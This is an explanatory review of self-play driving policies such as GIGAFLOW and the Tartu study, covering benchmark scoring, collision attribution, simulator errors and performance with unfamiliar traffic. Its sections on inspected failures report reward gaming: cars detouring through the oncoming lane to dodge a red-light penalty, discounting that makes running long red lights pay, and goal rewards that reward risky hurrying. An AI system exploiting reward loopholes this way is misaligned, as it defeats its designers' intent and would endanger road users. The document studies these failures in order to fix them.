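The driving score is roughly the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Running a red light reduces the factor by nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. On CARLA's own testing routes, the GIGAFLOW policy scored 93 and the best earlier driving program scored 90. On the LAV routes, the scores were 99 and 92, and on Longest6 they were 92 and 83. The LAV difference may be partly due to chance, since the earlier program's score varied by 9 points across three runs.

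All these drivers received the exact positions of the other road users and a perfect map, which CARLA's public competition does not normally provide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues adapted the competition's software to supply this information, as the developers of the rival program had done before them. That program is a hand-designed expert built to teach camera-based systems. The comparison is fair because both programs had it, but it does not show how GIGAFLOW's policy would rank against cars that have to find other road users in camera images.

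The roads were also less new to the policy than those in the other two benchmarks. It had trained on distorted CARLA maps, so it had probably driven most of the test roads in some form, though not with CARLA's traffic. Still, it had off-road infractions on the testing routes and Longest6, while the expert had none. It made up for them by completing more of its routes than the expert did and, on Longest6, by hitting fewer vehicles.

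When Sisask and colleagues trained similar policies independently, their scores on CARLA and Waymax fell short of GIGAFLOW's.

### Who was at fault

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched a video of every collision in nuPlan and Waymax and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | nuPlan, 1,118 scenes | Waymax, 44,097 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scene began with a collision, or sensor errors placed a road user inside the car | 9 | 78 |
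| Unreactive pedestrian walked into the car | 4 | – |
| Behaviour of the scripted traffic | 2, by running lights | 104 |
| Policy at fault and able to avoid it | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **187** |

They also describe other factors in the five collisions they attributed to the policy. In one, the policy was trying to escape an IDM car approaching fast from behind.

If this sorting is right, the policy causes one avoidable collision per 8,800 or so Waymax scenes, or one every 20 hours of driving. Counting all 187 collisions, it has one every 31 minutes. Much of the difference from the 17.5 years in the long test must come from flawed recordings, crude scripted drivers and the long test's easier conditions.

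The researchers who designed the policy also judged the collisions. They published the videos, so others can check their verdicts, but they report no independent review or second judge. The policy's score of 98.4% for avoiding at-fault collisions implies that it was at fault in about 18 scenes under nuPlan's rules, while the researchers found it at fault in none. The figure of 18 may differ from 15 because the score averages several runs.

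Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute the vast majority of infractions on all three benchmarks to the benchmarks themselves, but their breakdown is less complete for CARLA. They attribute 33% of CARLA infractions to gridlock caused by the scripted traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. The paper does not break down the remaining 31%.

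A collision can be correctly blamed on the other car even though the policy broke a driving convention. Suppose a human driver on a motorway slowed down to let another car merge. In Waymax, the merging car follows its recorded path, and IDM makes it react only to what is directly ahead. If the policy does not slow down to leave the gap that the human left, the merging car hits it from the side. This would look like an IDM car "swerving directly into" the policy, which is how Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe some of the collisions they call unavoidable. Finding out how many of the 104 collisions were of this kind would require comparing each one with the original recording.

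Sorting the rival methods' failures in the same way would also reduce their number, at least a little. About 0.4% of GIGAFLOW's Waymax scenes ended in a collision that the researchers called unavoidable. If behaviour cloning had the same share of unavoidable collisions, more than 4% of its scenes would still contain other collisions, so GIGAFLOW's lead over that method doesn't depend on who judges the videos.

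### What log replay adds

Log replay tests a policy among cars that repeat the recorded movements of real drivers. Those drivers were responding to the human whose car the policy now controls, so the replayed cars don't react to what the policy does. Suppose the human crossed a junction at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind. If a more cautious policy slows to 5 m/s, the replayed car keeps going at 10 m/s and reaches its rear bumper three seconds later.

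*NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on that benchmark, cites earlier work in which such unreactive behaviour caused the vast majority of interventions in simulated driving. Montali and colleagues say that replaying recorded cars heavily overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because the replayed cars cannot leave their route. The error grows over time as the tested car moves farther from where the human was.

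Log replay and IDM therefore have opposite flaws. An IDM car adapts to nearly any order at a junction, while a replayed car keeps to the recorded order whatever the policy does. Results under log replay therefore depend more on whether the policy follows human conventions about who goes first. If the recorded car went first and the policy also tries to go first, they may crash, and a policy that has learned the opposite of the human rule should crash repeatedly.

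A crash in log replay does not prove that the policy followed the wrong rule. The policy may have followed the right rule but arrived a second earlier than the human did and hit a recorded car that could not react. An attentive driver would have let it through. A policy can also avoid crashes without knowing any rule if it is overly cautious and brakes for every car that keeps coming.

Comparing the same encounters under log replay and IDM would narrow this down. A policy that goes when it is another car's turn should get through with IDM and crash in replay, and the recording would show which human driver had waited. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not report nuPlan's non-reactive score, so their results do not allow this comparison.

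### How the realism score works

The third kind of test compares simulated traffic with human traffic and does not measure how well anyone drove. Montali and colleagues designed it for the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for programs that simulate realistic road users. A program receives the first 1.1 seconds of a Waymo recording and must continue it for eight seconds, in 32 different versions, with up to 128 road users.

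The calculation has four steps:

1. For each road user that counts, measure nine things in the 32 versions, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object.
2. Sort the values of each measurement into a histogram. For speed, there are up to 2,560 values, one for each of the 80 time steps in each version.
3. Look up how probable the recorded human's values are according to this histogram, and average over time.
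4. Average over all scenes and combine the nine results, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road.

If p(xₜ) is the histogram's probability for the human's value at step t, and there are N steps with valid data, the result for one measurement is

m = exp[(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ)]

Suppose a human stood still for half the time and drove at 10 m/s for the other half. A program that always drives at 10 m/s will produce almost no simulated speeds of zero, so m will be close to 0. A program that stands still in half of its 32 versions and drives at 10 m/s in the other half gives each of the human's speeds a probability of 0.5, so m is 0.5.

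An exact copy of the human's drive would also get 0.5 in this example, because the histogram mixes values from all time steps. For the same reason, the recorded humans score only 0.722 on the full test, which Montali and colleagues regard as the practical maximum. They chose to mix the time steps so that a program need not reproduce each action at exactly the right moment.

The bottom of the scale is also above zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that keeping every road user motionless scores 0.501, because standing cars rarely crash or leave the road, and real cars spend much of their time standing or driving straight. GIGAFLOW's score of 0.619 is a little over halfway from the score for motionless traffic to the score for the recorded humans.

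| Measurement | Approximate weight | Recorded humans | GIGAFLOW | Motionless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9% | 0.561 | 0.261 | 0.041 |
| Acceleration | 9% | 0.330 | 0.253 | 0.061 |
| Turning speed | 9% | 0.563 | 0.506 | 0.498 |
| Turning acceleration | 9% | 0.489 | 0.476 | 0.320 |
| Distance to nearest object | 9% | 0.485 | 0.316 | 0.055 |
| Time to collision | 9% | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.736 |
| Distance to road edge | 9% | 0.713 | 0.545 | 0.241 |
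| Collisions | 18% | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Leaving the road | 18% | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
| **Total** | | **0.722** | **0.619** | **0.501** |

GIGAFLOW's total score is higher than those of several models trained on the Waymo recordings, including Wayformer at 0.575 and MTR+++ at 0.608. The best entry in the comparison reached 0.659. These rankings are approximate, because GIGAFLOW's score comes from the validation scenes and most of the others come from a separate test set.

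This is a good result for a policy trained without human data, but speed was among its weakest components. It scored less than half as much as the humans for speed, and less than any of the models trained on recordings. Speed accounts for about a quarter of the total gap between GIGAFLOW and the humans. Part of the reason may be that the policy's training reward had no penalty for speeding. Another possible reason is that the policy did not know where the recorded drivers were going. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to pick plausible destinations from the map, and a car heading somewhere else may well drive at a different speed from the recorded driver.

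Part of the score has little to do with the policy. The pedestrians followed a simple scripted rule: they walked straight on and stopped if a collision with a vehicle was less than half a second away. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added random noise to every position, with a standard deviation of 0.0125, presumably in metres, which raised the total score from about 0.60 to 0.62.

Noise of about a centimetre affects the score because the score uses speeds and accelerations calculated from positions a tenth of a second apart. An error of 1.25 centimetres in each position produces a typical error of 0.18 m/s in speed and about 3 m/s² in acceleration. The recorded positions contain similar errors from Waymo's sensors, so a simulated car that moves smoothly looks unlike the recorded ones. Adding noise made the simulated motion resemble the recordings more closely but did not make the driving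 more human.

Careful driving can lower the score. If a recorded road user overlaps with another object, a realistic simulation is supposed to produce an overlap too. Recorded pedestrians count as leaving the road in 85% of cases, presumably mostly because they are on the pavement. Montali and colleagues note that distracted drivers and close calls are part of real traffic, so a program that avoids every collision leaves out some of what people do.

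### Realism and the order at a junction

In the realism test, unlike in the planning benchmarks, copies of the GIGAFLOW policy controlled all the cars and bicycles. No copy had to deal with a human or a different program, so if the copies went through junctions in a strange order, only the comparison with the recordings could reveal it.

The score is poorly suited to revealing a reversed order, because none of its nine measurements records who went first. The histogram ignores the order of events, so a car that waits for four seconds and then drives for four has the same distribution of speeds as one that drives first and then waits. A reversed order may still show up in other ways, for instance if one car never has to stop, but the score does not distinguish this from a car that drives too fast.

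The average also dilutes rare encounters. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official score covers only selected road users, and separately measures abnormal events among all the moving ones. Counting more road users does not solve the problem by itself, because most of them are not negotiating with anyone at a given moment. Cornelisse and colleagues report a higher realism score after adding human data to self-play, but for the same reason, that does not necessarily mean the cars yield more like people.

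If one scored car in 50 goes when it is another driver's turn, and its own score falls by 0.2 as a result, the overall score would fall by 0.004. That is a fifth of the change caused by the centimetre of noise.

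## Inspected failures: exploited rewards, missing traffic rules and simulator errors

Researchers have to watch recordings to find out why a policy failed, because a benchmark score only counts failures. The policy may have exploited a gap in its reward, or broken a traffic rule because nothing in training favoured the rule. The map, the physics or the benchmark may contain an error. The policy may also have acted as if another driver would give way, as a copy of itself would have done. Missing rules and reliance on other drivers are relevant to whether conventions transfer to human traffic, while exploited rewards and errors mostly concern the simulator.

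### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues give the most detailed account of such failures. They want to drive a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, about three times as much road as GIGAFLOW's eight original maps. The map includes roundabouts, residential streets where the car from the right goes first, and signal-controlled junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes.

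Each training episode takes place in a 200-metre-wide square of the city and lasts 20 to 40 seconds. The simulator places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians. Traffic lights are off in half the episodes. In the others, each light changes at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds. The reward closely follows GIGAFLOW's, with random weights for each driver, but has no penalty at stop lines. The map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers did not want cars to stop at every line.

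They trained two networks, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW's. One, called Deep Sets, resembles GIGAFLOW's network but has some memory. The other is a Transformer, which relates every observed object to every other and has no memory. Each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. In that time Deep Sets collected 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer 57, compared with 9,500 years for GIGAFLOW.

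Both networks scored far below GIGAFLOW on CARLA:

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving score, LAV routes** | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| **Driving score, Longest6** | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| **Driving score, testing routes** | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed, testing routes | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Factor for infractions, testing routes | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Rate of red-light violations, testing routes | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
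| Rate of stop-sign violations, testing routes | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Rate of leaving the road, testing routes | 3.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Rate of vehicle collisions, testing routes | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Deep Sets often left the road and finished little more than half of its routes. The Transformer completed 84%, so it could have scored up to 84 without infractions. On the testing routes, it hit other vehicles no more often than GIGAFLOW and left the road about as often, so most of the points it lost there must come from red lights and stop signs. On Waymax, its collision rate was 2.2%, five times GIGAFLOW's, so it also drove worse in close traffic.

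The short training probably explains part of the gap. After about six billion steps, or 57 years of driving, GIGAFLOW's cars in the far left lane still usually failed to merge. Network size may matter less, since larger networks made little difference in Sisask and colleagues' early experiments. However, more training makes a policy better at what the reward favours, so it is unlikely to teach a rule that the reward leaves out.

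The researchers watched recordings of three groups of failures. The last column of this table gives the most likely kind of cause:

| Failures inspected | What happened | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 red-light violations in CARLA | Car had already crossed the line when the light turned red | 84% | Different definitions of a violation |
| | Car went round the line through the oncoming lane | 16% | Exploited reward |
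| 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA | Nobody to yield to | 62% | Missing incentive |
| | Car yielded, but before or after the sign | 24% | Missing incentive |
| | Car drove on and created danger | 14% | Missing incentive, perhaps reliance on others |
| 56 failures in Waymax | Car clipped the road edge or passed another vehicle too closely | 45% | Imprecise driving |
| | Another vehicle appeared inside or just in front of the car | 20% | Simulator error |
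| | Car hit a vehicle that braked | 14% | Lack of skill or reliance on others |
| | Car entered another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% | Lack of skill or reliance on others |
| | Other | 10% | – |

### A way round the red light

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A driver loses up to 1 point for crossing the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can avoid the penalty by entering the junction on the wrong side of the road. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 110 inspected violations to this exploit.

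Driving on the wrong side has its own penalty, but it is tiny for many drivers. If the detour takes two seconds, or 20 steps, the wrong-way penalty totals at most 0.05 for half of the drivers in training, while crossing the red line subtracts 0.5 on average. Waiting avoids both penalties, so the detour is better than waiting if the time it saves is worth more than the wrong-way penalty.

All the penalty weights were at their maximum in the tests, so the same detour would have subtracted about 0.5, but the cars still took it. One network controls both careless and careful drivers, so a habit that increases reward for the careless ones may have carried over to the careful ones.

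The other 84% of violations occur because the two simulators define running a red light differently. The Tartu simulator penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. A car that crosses the line on yellow can therefore violate CARLA's rule without violating the one it trained on. As a result, CARLA's score makes the policy look more reckless at traffic lights than the recordings do.

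This mismatch can explain only part of the gap to GIGAFLOW. If the same split applies to the testing routes, excluding the mismatched cases would reduce the Transformer's violation rate from 2.20 to about 0.35, still 35 times GIGAFLOW's. Sisask and colleagues call GIGAFLOW's low rate interesting because, to their knowledge, it modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way.

A stronger penalty for driving on the wrong side does not seem to explain the difference between GIGAFLOW and the Tartu simulator. At the heaviest weights, two seconds in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s subtract 0.3 from the reward in GIGAFLOW, less than in the Tartu simulator. GIGAFLOW's policy trained for much longer and on distorted versions of the test maps, and either could explain the difference. The exploit is a weakness of the Tartu version, but GIGAFLOW's results suggest that self-play with this kind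 of reward does not always lead to it.

To remove the loophole, the researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red.

### Why GIGAFLOW's red lights last ten seconds at most

Even without a loophole, discounting can make running a red light worthwhile, as in the earlier example with a single waypoint. If V is the value of all the rewards ahead, a wait of t seconds loses

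V · (1 − 0.999^(t/0.3))

Suppose a driver has three waypoints and a final goal just beyond the light, so V is 4. The driver also has GIGAFLOW's maximum red-light penalty of 1.

| Length of the wait | Loss from waiting | Loss from running the light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.13 | 1 |
| 60 seconds | 0.73 | 1 |
| 86 seconds | 1.00 | 1 |
| 120 seconds | 1.32 | 1 |

Running the red light gives the higher return if the light lasts longer than 86 seconds, unless the risk of a crash outweighs the gain. The threshold depends on how much reward lies ahead, and it rises to about three and a half minutes if V is 2.

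Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training, which removes most of this incentive to run them. With V at 4, only drivers with a red-light weight below 0.13 gain by running a ten-second light. About one driver in eight has a weight that low, which fits the designers' aim of including some drivers who run lights.

The policy has no memory, so its lawful behaviour at longer lights depends on a simulator artefact that the designers deliberately introduced. A policy with memory might behave differently once a light had lasted longer than any in training.

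With a discount factor closer to 1, an agent would lose less discounted reward by waiting. At 0.9999, it would lose only 0.16 during a two-minute wait. But the value estimate would have to predict rewards much further ahead, which tends to make training less stable.

A reward can also make a policy wait when it should drive. *CaRL* describes a policy trained without self-play, using an older reward function called Roach. The policy stops at green lights because waiting involves no risk of collision. Policies with this reward also slow down as they approach a green light, presumably to improve their chance of catching the next red one.

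### Goals that make cars hurry

GPUDrive's cars disappear when they reach their goals, and discounting makes the goal reward worth more the sooner they arrive. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* uses a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, so rewards lose value about 30 times as fast as in GIGAFLOW. Reaching the goal is worth 0.61 after five seconds and 0.45 after eight.

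This difference can make large risks worthwhile. Suppose a car can save those three seconds by squeezing past another vehicle, and any collision would happen four seconds into the scene. Discounting reduces the collision penalty from 0.75 to 0.50. Because the simulator lets a crashed car continue to its goal, the car gains on average if the chance of a collision is below about 31%, assuming the collision is counted only once. The trained cars rarely collide, so either such choices seldom come up or repeated penalties discourage them.

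*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of removing cars at their goals. The cars have an incentive to accelerate unnaturally, and the scene becomes easier as more of them disappear. If the simulator leaves the cars in place, most of them stop at their goals, which also makes the traffic unrealistic. These qualitative observations do not show how much these effects change the trained policy.

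Chang and colleagues hide the goals from their cars during part of training so that the cars depend less on knowing them. *TerraZero* also hides the goal sometimes. When a car reaches its goal, it either gets another one farther along the road or stops.

On motorways, a car in the lane next to its fixed goal may swerve at the last moment, when the goal is directly to its left or right. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) prevents this by ending a car's run as soon as its goal is no longer ahead of it. The rule also saves computation early in training, when many cars drive away from their goals.

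The treatment of crashed cars has side effects too, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* compares three options:

- **Let the car continue with a penalty.** Random driving at the start of training earns many penalties and few rewards, so cars may learn to stand still.
- **Remove the car.** Most runs then end within ten steps early in training, and the policy may behave unrealistically in a later test that leaves crashed cars in the scene.
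- **Stop the car where it crashed.** This is closest to reality, but the other cars must also learn to drive around it.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* stops cars that collide, leave the road or run a red light. Its drivers therefore meet more stationary obstacles, most of them caused by other drivers' mistakes.

### Traffic rules without a reward

Most of the inspected stop-sign violations were harmless. In 62% of them, the car drove past the sign when there was nobody to yield to, which is how Sisask and colleagues wanted it to behave. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. The remaining 14%, about 16 cases, were dangerous. These percentages are shares of violations, so they do not measure how often the policy handled a stop sign correctly.

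GIGAFLOW's policy hardly ever ran a stop sign in CARLA, even though the detailed definition of its reward mentions only red lights. A policy with no incentive to stop would be unlikely to stop at nearly every empty junction. GIGAFLOW's training therefore probably penalised running stop signs, or the test presented the signs to the policy as red lights.

Sisask and colleagues tested right of way more directly by staging 63 junction encounters between two copies of the Transformer policy. The copies never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 37 encounters and the side-road car in 26. If both cars were equally likely to give way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the results don't clearly show that the stop line affected which car went first.

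In the one scenario where hiding the line changed the outcome, the side-road car yielded only when it could not observe the line. The copies may rely on small differences in position, speed or angle of approach. Human drivers also use such cues, but on a real main road they expect the sign to take precedence.

The policy did learn to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it turned from the wrong lane only once. The reward has no term for this rule, but a car that turns from the wrong lane may cut across its neighbours, so the collision penalty discourages such turns. At a stop line, the cars can avoid a collision whichever one goes first, so the penalty favours neither order.

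The timing of these lane changes was less human. For right turns, the car started a gradual lane change almost immediately in about 90% of cases. For left turns, it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. Copies of the same policy may cope well with such late changes, but a human driver in the next lane would have little warning, especially since the simulated cars have no indicators.

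The results at crosswalks are mixed. In 64 scenarios with a pedestrian waiting at the roadside, the car stopped in 39%. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with the pedestrian walking across:

| What the car did when the pedestrian walked | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Crossed behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Crossed in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count crossing behind the pedestrian as yielding, which gives a total of 85%. If yielding required the car to stop, the total would be 14%.

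The training conditions may explain why the cars tend to pass behind pedestrians. Pedestrians in the simulator follow fixed paths and never hesitate or turn back, so a car can safely aim for the space they are about to leave. The policy also receives no label identifying them as pedestrians, only properties such as size and speed. A real pedestrian might stop or step back when a car approaches, but training did not include such reactions.

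The Tartu simulator's reward also has no penalty for speeding, and the researchers do not list the speed limit among the inputs. On Waymax, the Transformer drove 20% farther than the human drivers did in the same time, Deep Sets 37% farther and GIGAFLOW 7% farther.

Developers can add some of these rules to the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues, who developed PufferDrive 2.0, planned a wide set of rewards for law-abiding driving in version 3.0. Other rules are harder to express as a formula. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

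### Errors in the map and the physics

When a policy rarely crashes, simulator errors can cause most of the remaining crashes. In GIGAFLOW's long test, a car averaged about eight billion steps between incidents. A bug that caused one false collision per billion steps would have produced about eight times as many incidents as the researchers finally measured.

During development, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that even extremely rare bugs accounted for most of the collisions and off-road events whenever they were present. The researchers trained many policies to a high standard, then watched videos of the failures to separate coding errors and numerical inaccuracies from bad decisions. Each round revealed new bugs, and fixing them improved both training and benchmark results. The team also built simplified versions of the simulator for testing. In the smallest, with a single car, a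 policy finished training in under 20 minutes, so the team could repeatedly retrain from scratch to detect new errors.

Most of the remaining off-road events happened at thin gaps in the road surface, often between neighbouring lanes. Some of these gaps were less than a millimetre wide and came from inaccuracies in the map files. If the corner of a car fell into a gap, the simulator counted the car as off the road. The researchers therefore changed the simulator to treat any point within 15 centimetres of the road as on the road during training.

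Watching collisions reveals simulator errors that hurt the policy. It can miss errors the policy benefits from, because a car that exploits unrealistic physics, as the early Tartu agents did in sharp curves, may not crash.

The friction limit that Sisask and colleagues added caps each car's total acceleration at gravity times a coefficient of friction, which is chosen at random for each car between 0.7 and 1.3. A car that enters a turn too fast follows a wider curve than the policy commanded. At 50 km/h, a car that attempts a turn with a ten-metre radius now follows a radius of 28 metres with the lowest friction and 15 metres with the highest. To keep to the ten-metre radius, it has to slow to about 30 km/h with the lowest friction and 41 km/h with the highest.

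The policy does not observe the friction coefficient, so it cannot set its cornering speed to the exact limit in advance and has an incentive to leave a margin. Still, the upper end of the range is more grip than ordinary tyres usually have, even on a dry road.

Errors in benchmarks and recordings also affect results. CARLA represents a light pole with a box that extends over the lane, so the Tartu researchers left such objects out of the observation. As a result, the cars occasionally hit them. CARLA can also give the wrong state for a pedestrian who has collided with another road user, which can cause false collisions with the tested car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed such pedestrians from the scene. In GPUDrive, Kazemkhani and colleagues made cars with unreachable goals replay their recorded movements, so those cars do not react to other road users.

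### Counting on the other driver

The Tartu policies got stuck in 17% of their CARLA scenarios. One cause was a standoff in which the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while a scripted car came the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither made way for the other. The scripted car's behavior contributed to the standoff, since a human driver might have reversed or made room. In self-play, a copy of the policy might have done the same, so the policy might not have had to learn to resolve such standoffs alone. GIGAFLOW's policy never got stuck on these benchmarks, so not all self-play policies have this problem.

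The policies also got stuck in tight turns even though they had enough space to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training map had no similar turns. In 45% of the scenarios, the car left its route by driving the wrong way at a junction. This often seems to happen when stopped vehicles block the path to the next waypoint and the car goes another way.

The Transformer had 15 collisions with other vehicles across the three CARLA benchmarks. Two happened because the policy did not yield at a four-way stop, three happened while it was passing another vehicle in the oncoming lane, and five were side-swipes. These ten are consistent with either a driver who expects others to make room or one who misjudges distances. Of the other five, three were rear-end collisions caused by scripted cars, one involved a scripted car driving into oncoming traffic, and one was already present at the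 start.

In the Waymax recordings, the other vehicles' behavior may also have contributed to some failures. In 14% of the inspected failures, the policy hit a vehicle that braked in front of it or came from the side. Some of these vehicles may have braked harder than a real car could, which the Intelligent Driver Model allows. In another 11%, the policy moved into a vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. A vehicle driven by a copy of the policy might have moved over or slowed down in time.

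Data from training show more clearly how much a driver's safety depends on its partners. Sisask and colleagues recorded collisions during the last tenth of the Transformer's training, when each driver had a random collision weight between 0 and 1. In 49% of the collisions, at least one driver had a weight below 0.1, though only 19% of all pairs include such a driver. If the 49% includes pairs with two such drivers, a pair with one was about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none.

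Pairs of two careless drivers had the highest risk, making up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. In other pairs where one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. The researchers suggest that one driver has limited ability to avoid a collision without the other's help. Setting the Tartu policy to its most careful driving style may therefore give it little extra protection from a careless partner.

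## Experiments with unfamiliar or more varied traffic partners

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a self-play policy in PufferDrive and changed only what controlled the other cars. The policy did clearly worse with most unfamiliar partners. Co-authors Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky also helped develop PufferDrive, so the finding doesn't come from opponents of self-play. Other groups have instead varied the partners during training, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

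### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

The tested policy is a small network with some memory. It trained for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. Copies of it drove all the cars, receiving a fixed reward for reaching the goal and fixed penalties for colliding or leaving the road.

In the tests, the policy drives one car in a Waymo scene while something else controls the others. The last column gives each kind of traffic's realism score, on a newer version of the measure described earlier:

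| Traffic | How it works | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The tested policy drives every car | 0.64 |
| Aggressive | Self-play network with a low collision penalty | 0.67 |
| Normal | Same network with a high collision penalty | 0.68 |
| Cautious | Same network, which must also slow down at its goal | 0.65 |
| Mixture | All three styles in one scene | 0.67 |
| IDM | Car-following formula on lane centre lines | 0.67 |
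| SMART | Network trained to imitate the Waymo recordings | 0.74 |
| Replay | Recorded human movements, without reactions | 0.80 |

The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are three settings of a single reward-conditioned network, so they may share a convention for who goes first.

The researchers chose 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, judged by features such as how many recorded paths cross the tested car's path and how long it was close to a collision. They also drew 1,000 scenes at random. The score for each scene is

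score = (1 − at-fault collision) · (1 − off-road) · goal · (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · lane alignment + 0.3 · lane centring)

The first three factors are 0 or 1, so a car that causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal scores 0. The self-play policy, driving among copies of itself, reached 96.9% of its goals in the interactive scenes but scored only 59.5 out of 100, mainly because it drove uncomfortably and strayed from its lane.

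The next table shows how often the tested car caused a collision or reached its goal in the interactive scenes. For comparison, it also includes two other drivers, SMART and PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan tests.

| Traffic | Self-play: score | Self-play: collided | Self-play: goal | PDM-Closed: collided | PDM-Closed: goal | SMART: collided | SMART: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
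| Copies of self-play policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.6% | 35.2% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% | 0.7% | 30.4% | 6.5% | 40.9% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% | 1.0% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Mixture | 51.5 | 3.1% | 86.8% | 1.1% | 25.4% | 11.1% | 36.3% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% | 14.3% | 34.0% |
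| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.3% | 4.3% | 44.7% |
| Replay | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 8.7% | 46.4% |

The self-play policy did about as well with aggressive drivers as with copies of itself, and worse with all other drivers. It still scored higher than PDM-Closed and SMART in every kind of traffic in these scenes.

### Harder partners or unfamiliar ones

Some traffic may be harder for any driver, so a drop in performance alone would not show that the policy had adapted to driving with copies of itself. The other two drivers help to check this because neither trained with the self-play policy.

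The clearest sign that the self-play policy fits poorly with unfamiliar traffic comes from tests in which SMART controlled the other vehicles. The policy's goal-reaching rate was 15 percentage points lower than in self-play traffic, and it caused nine times as many collisions. PDM-Closed and SMART both reached slightly more goals in SMART traffic than in self-play traffic, and their collision rates hardly changed. SMART may have benefited from driving among copies of itself, but PDM-Closed had no such advantage.

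The evidence of overfitting from IDM traffic is weaker. As a driver, SMART also collided about four times as often among IDM cars as among self-play cars, though it had trained with neither. In the random scenes, switching from self-play to IDM traffic raised PDM-Closed's collision rate from 0.2% to 1.2% and the self-play policy's by a similar amount, from 0.3% to 1.4%. Distelzweig and colleagues interpret the self-play policy's low collision rate among its copies as overfitting, but some of it seems to come from self-play cars being easy for any driver to interact with.

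PDM-Closed and SMART both had their lowest collision rates when driving among the aggressive drivers, the fastest of the three styles. One possible reason is that cars disappear when they reach their goals, so fast drivers soon leave fewer cars around the tested car.

At-fault collisions account for only a small part of the drop in goals reached. When the partners changed from copies to IDM cars, the self-play policy's goal-reaching rate fell by 16.7 percentage points, but its at-fault collision rate rose by only 3.5 points. In most of the other failures, the car either ran out of time or had a collision that was counted as someone else's fault. Under the rules for assigning fault, a collision from the side generally doesn't count against a driver unless the driver was changing lanes. The at-fault rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy yields when it should, because a car that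 pulls out of a side road when it should have waited, and is then hit in the side, may not be counted as at fault.

### Why replayed traffic was the hardest

With replayed traffic, the self-play policy caused a collision in 21.2% of the interactive scenes and 9.5% of the random ones. Because replayed cars don't react, some of these collisions would happen whatever driving convention the policy followed. SMART had fewer collisions when it was the driver, perhaps because it tends to stay close to the path the human took.

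Some of the collisions may come from information missing from the policy's abstract observations, rather than from conflicting conventions. The simulator doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, but the recorded drivers obeyed them. At a junction with lights, the self-play policy can't see that its light is red, and may drive into replayed cars that had a green light. SMART's traffic could cause the same problem if it learned from the recordings to move when its side had a green light. Researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the comparison in scenes without lights or signs.

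### More training and a richer reward

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether the policy needed more training by taking checkpoints throughout training and running each one among copies of itself and among IDM cars. The collision rate among copies was close to zero at every checkpoint. Among IDM cars it was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training.

They also trained a policy with most of GIGAFLOW's reward terms, including those for comfort and lane position. They fixed the weights and penalized collisions and leaving the road much more heavily than in the simple reward. The gap between the policy's results with copies of itself and with IDM cars became even wider, so in this set-up neither more training nor a more detailed reward made the policy less dependent on its partners. But the longest runs had only a tenth as many steps as GIGAFLOW's.

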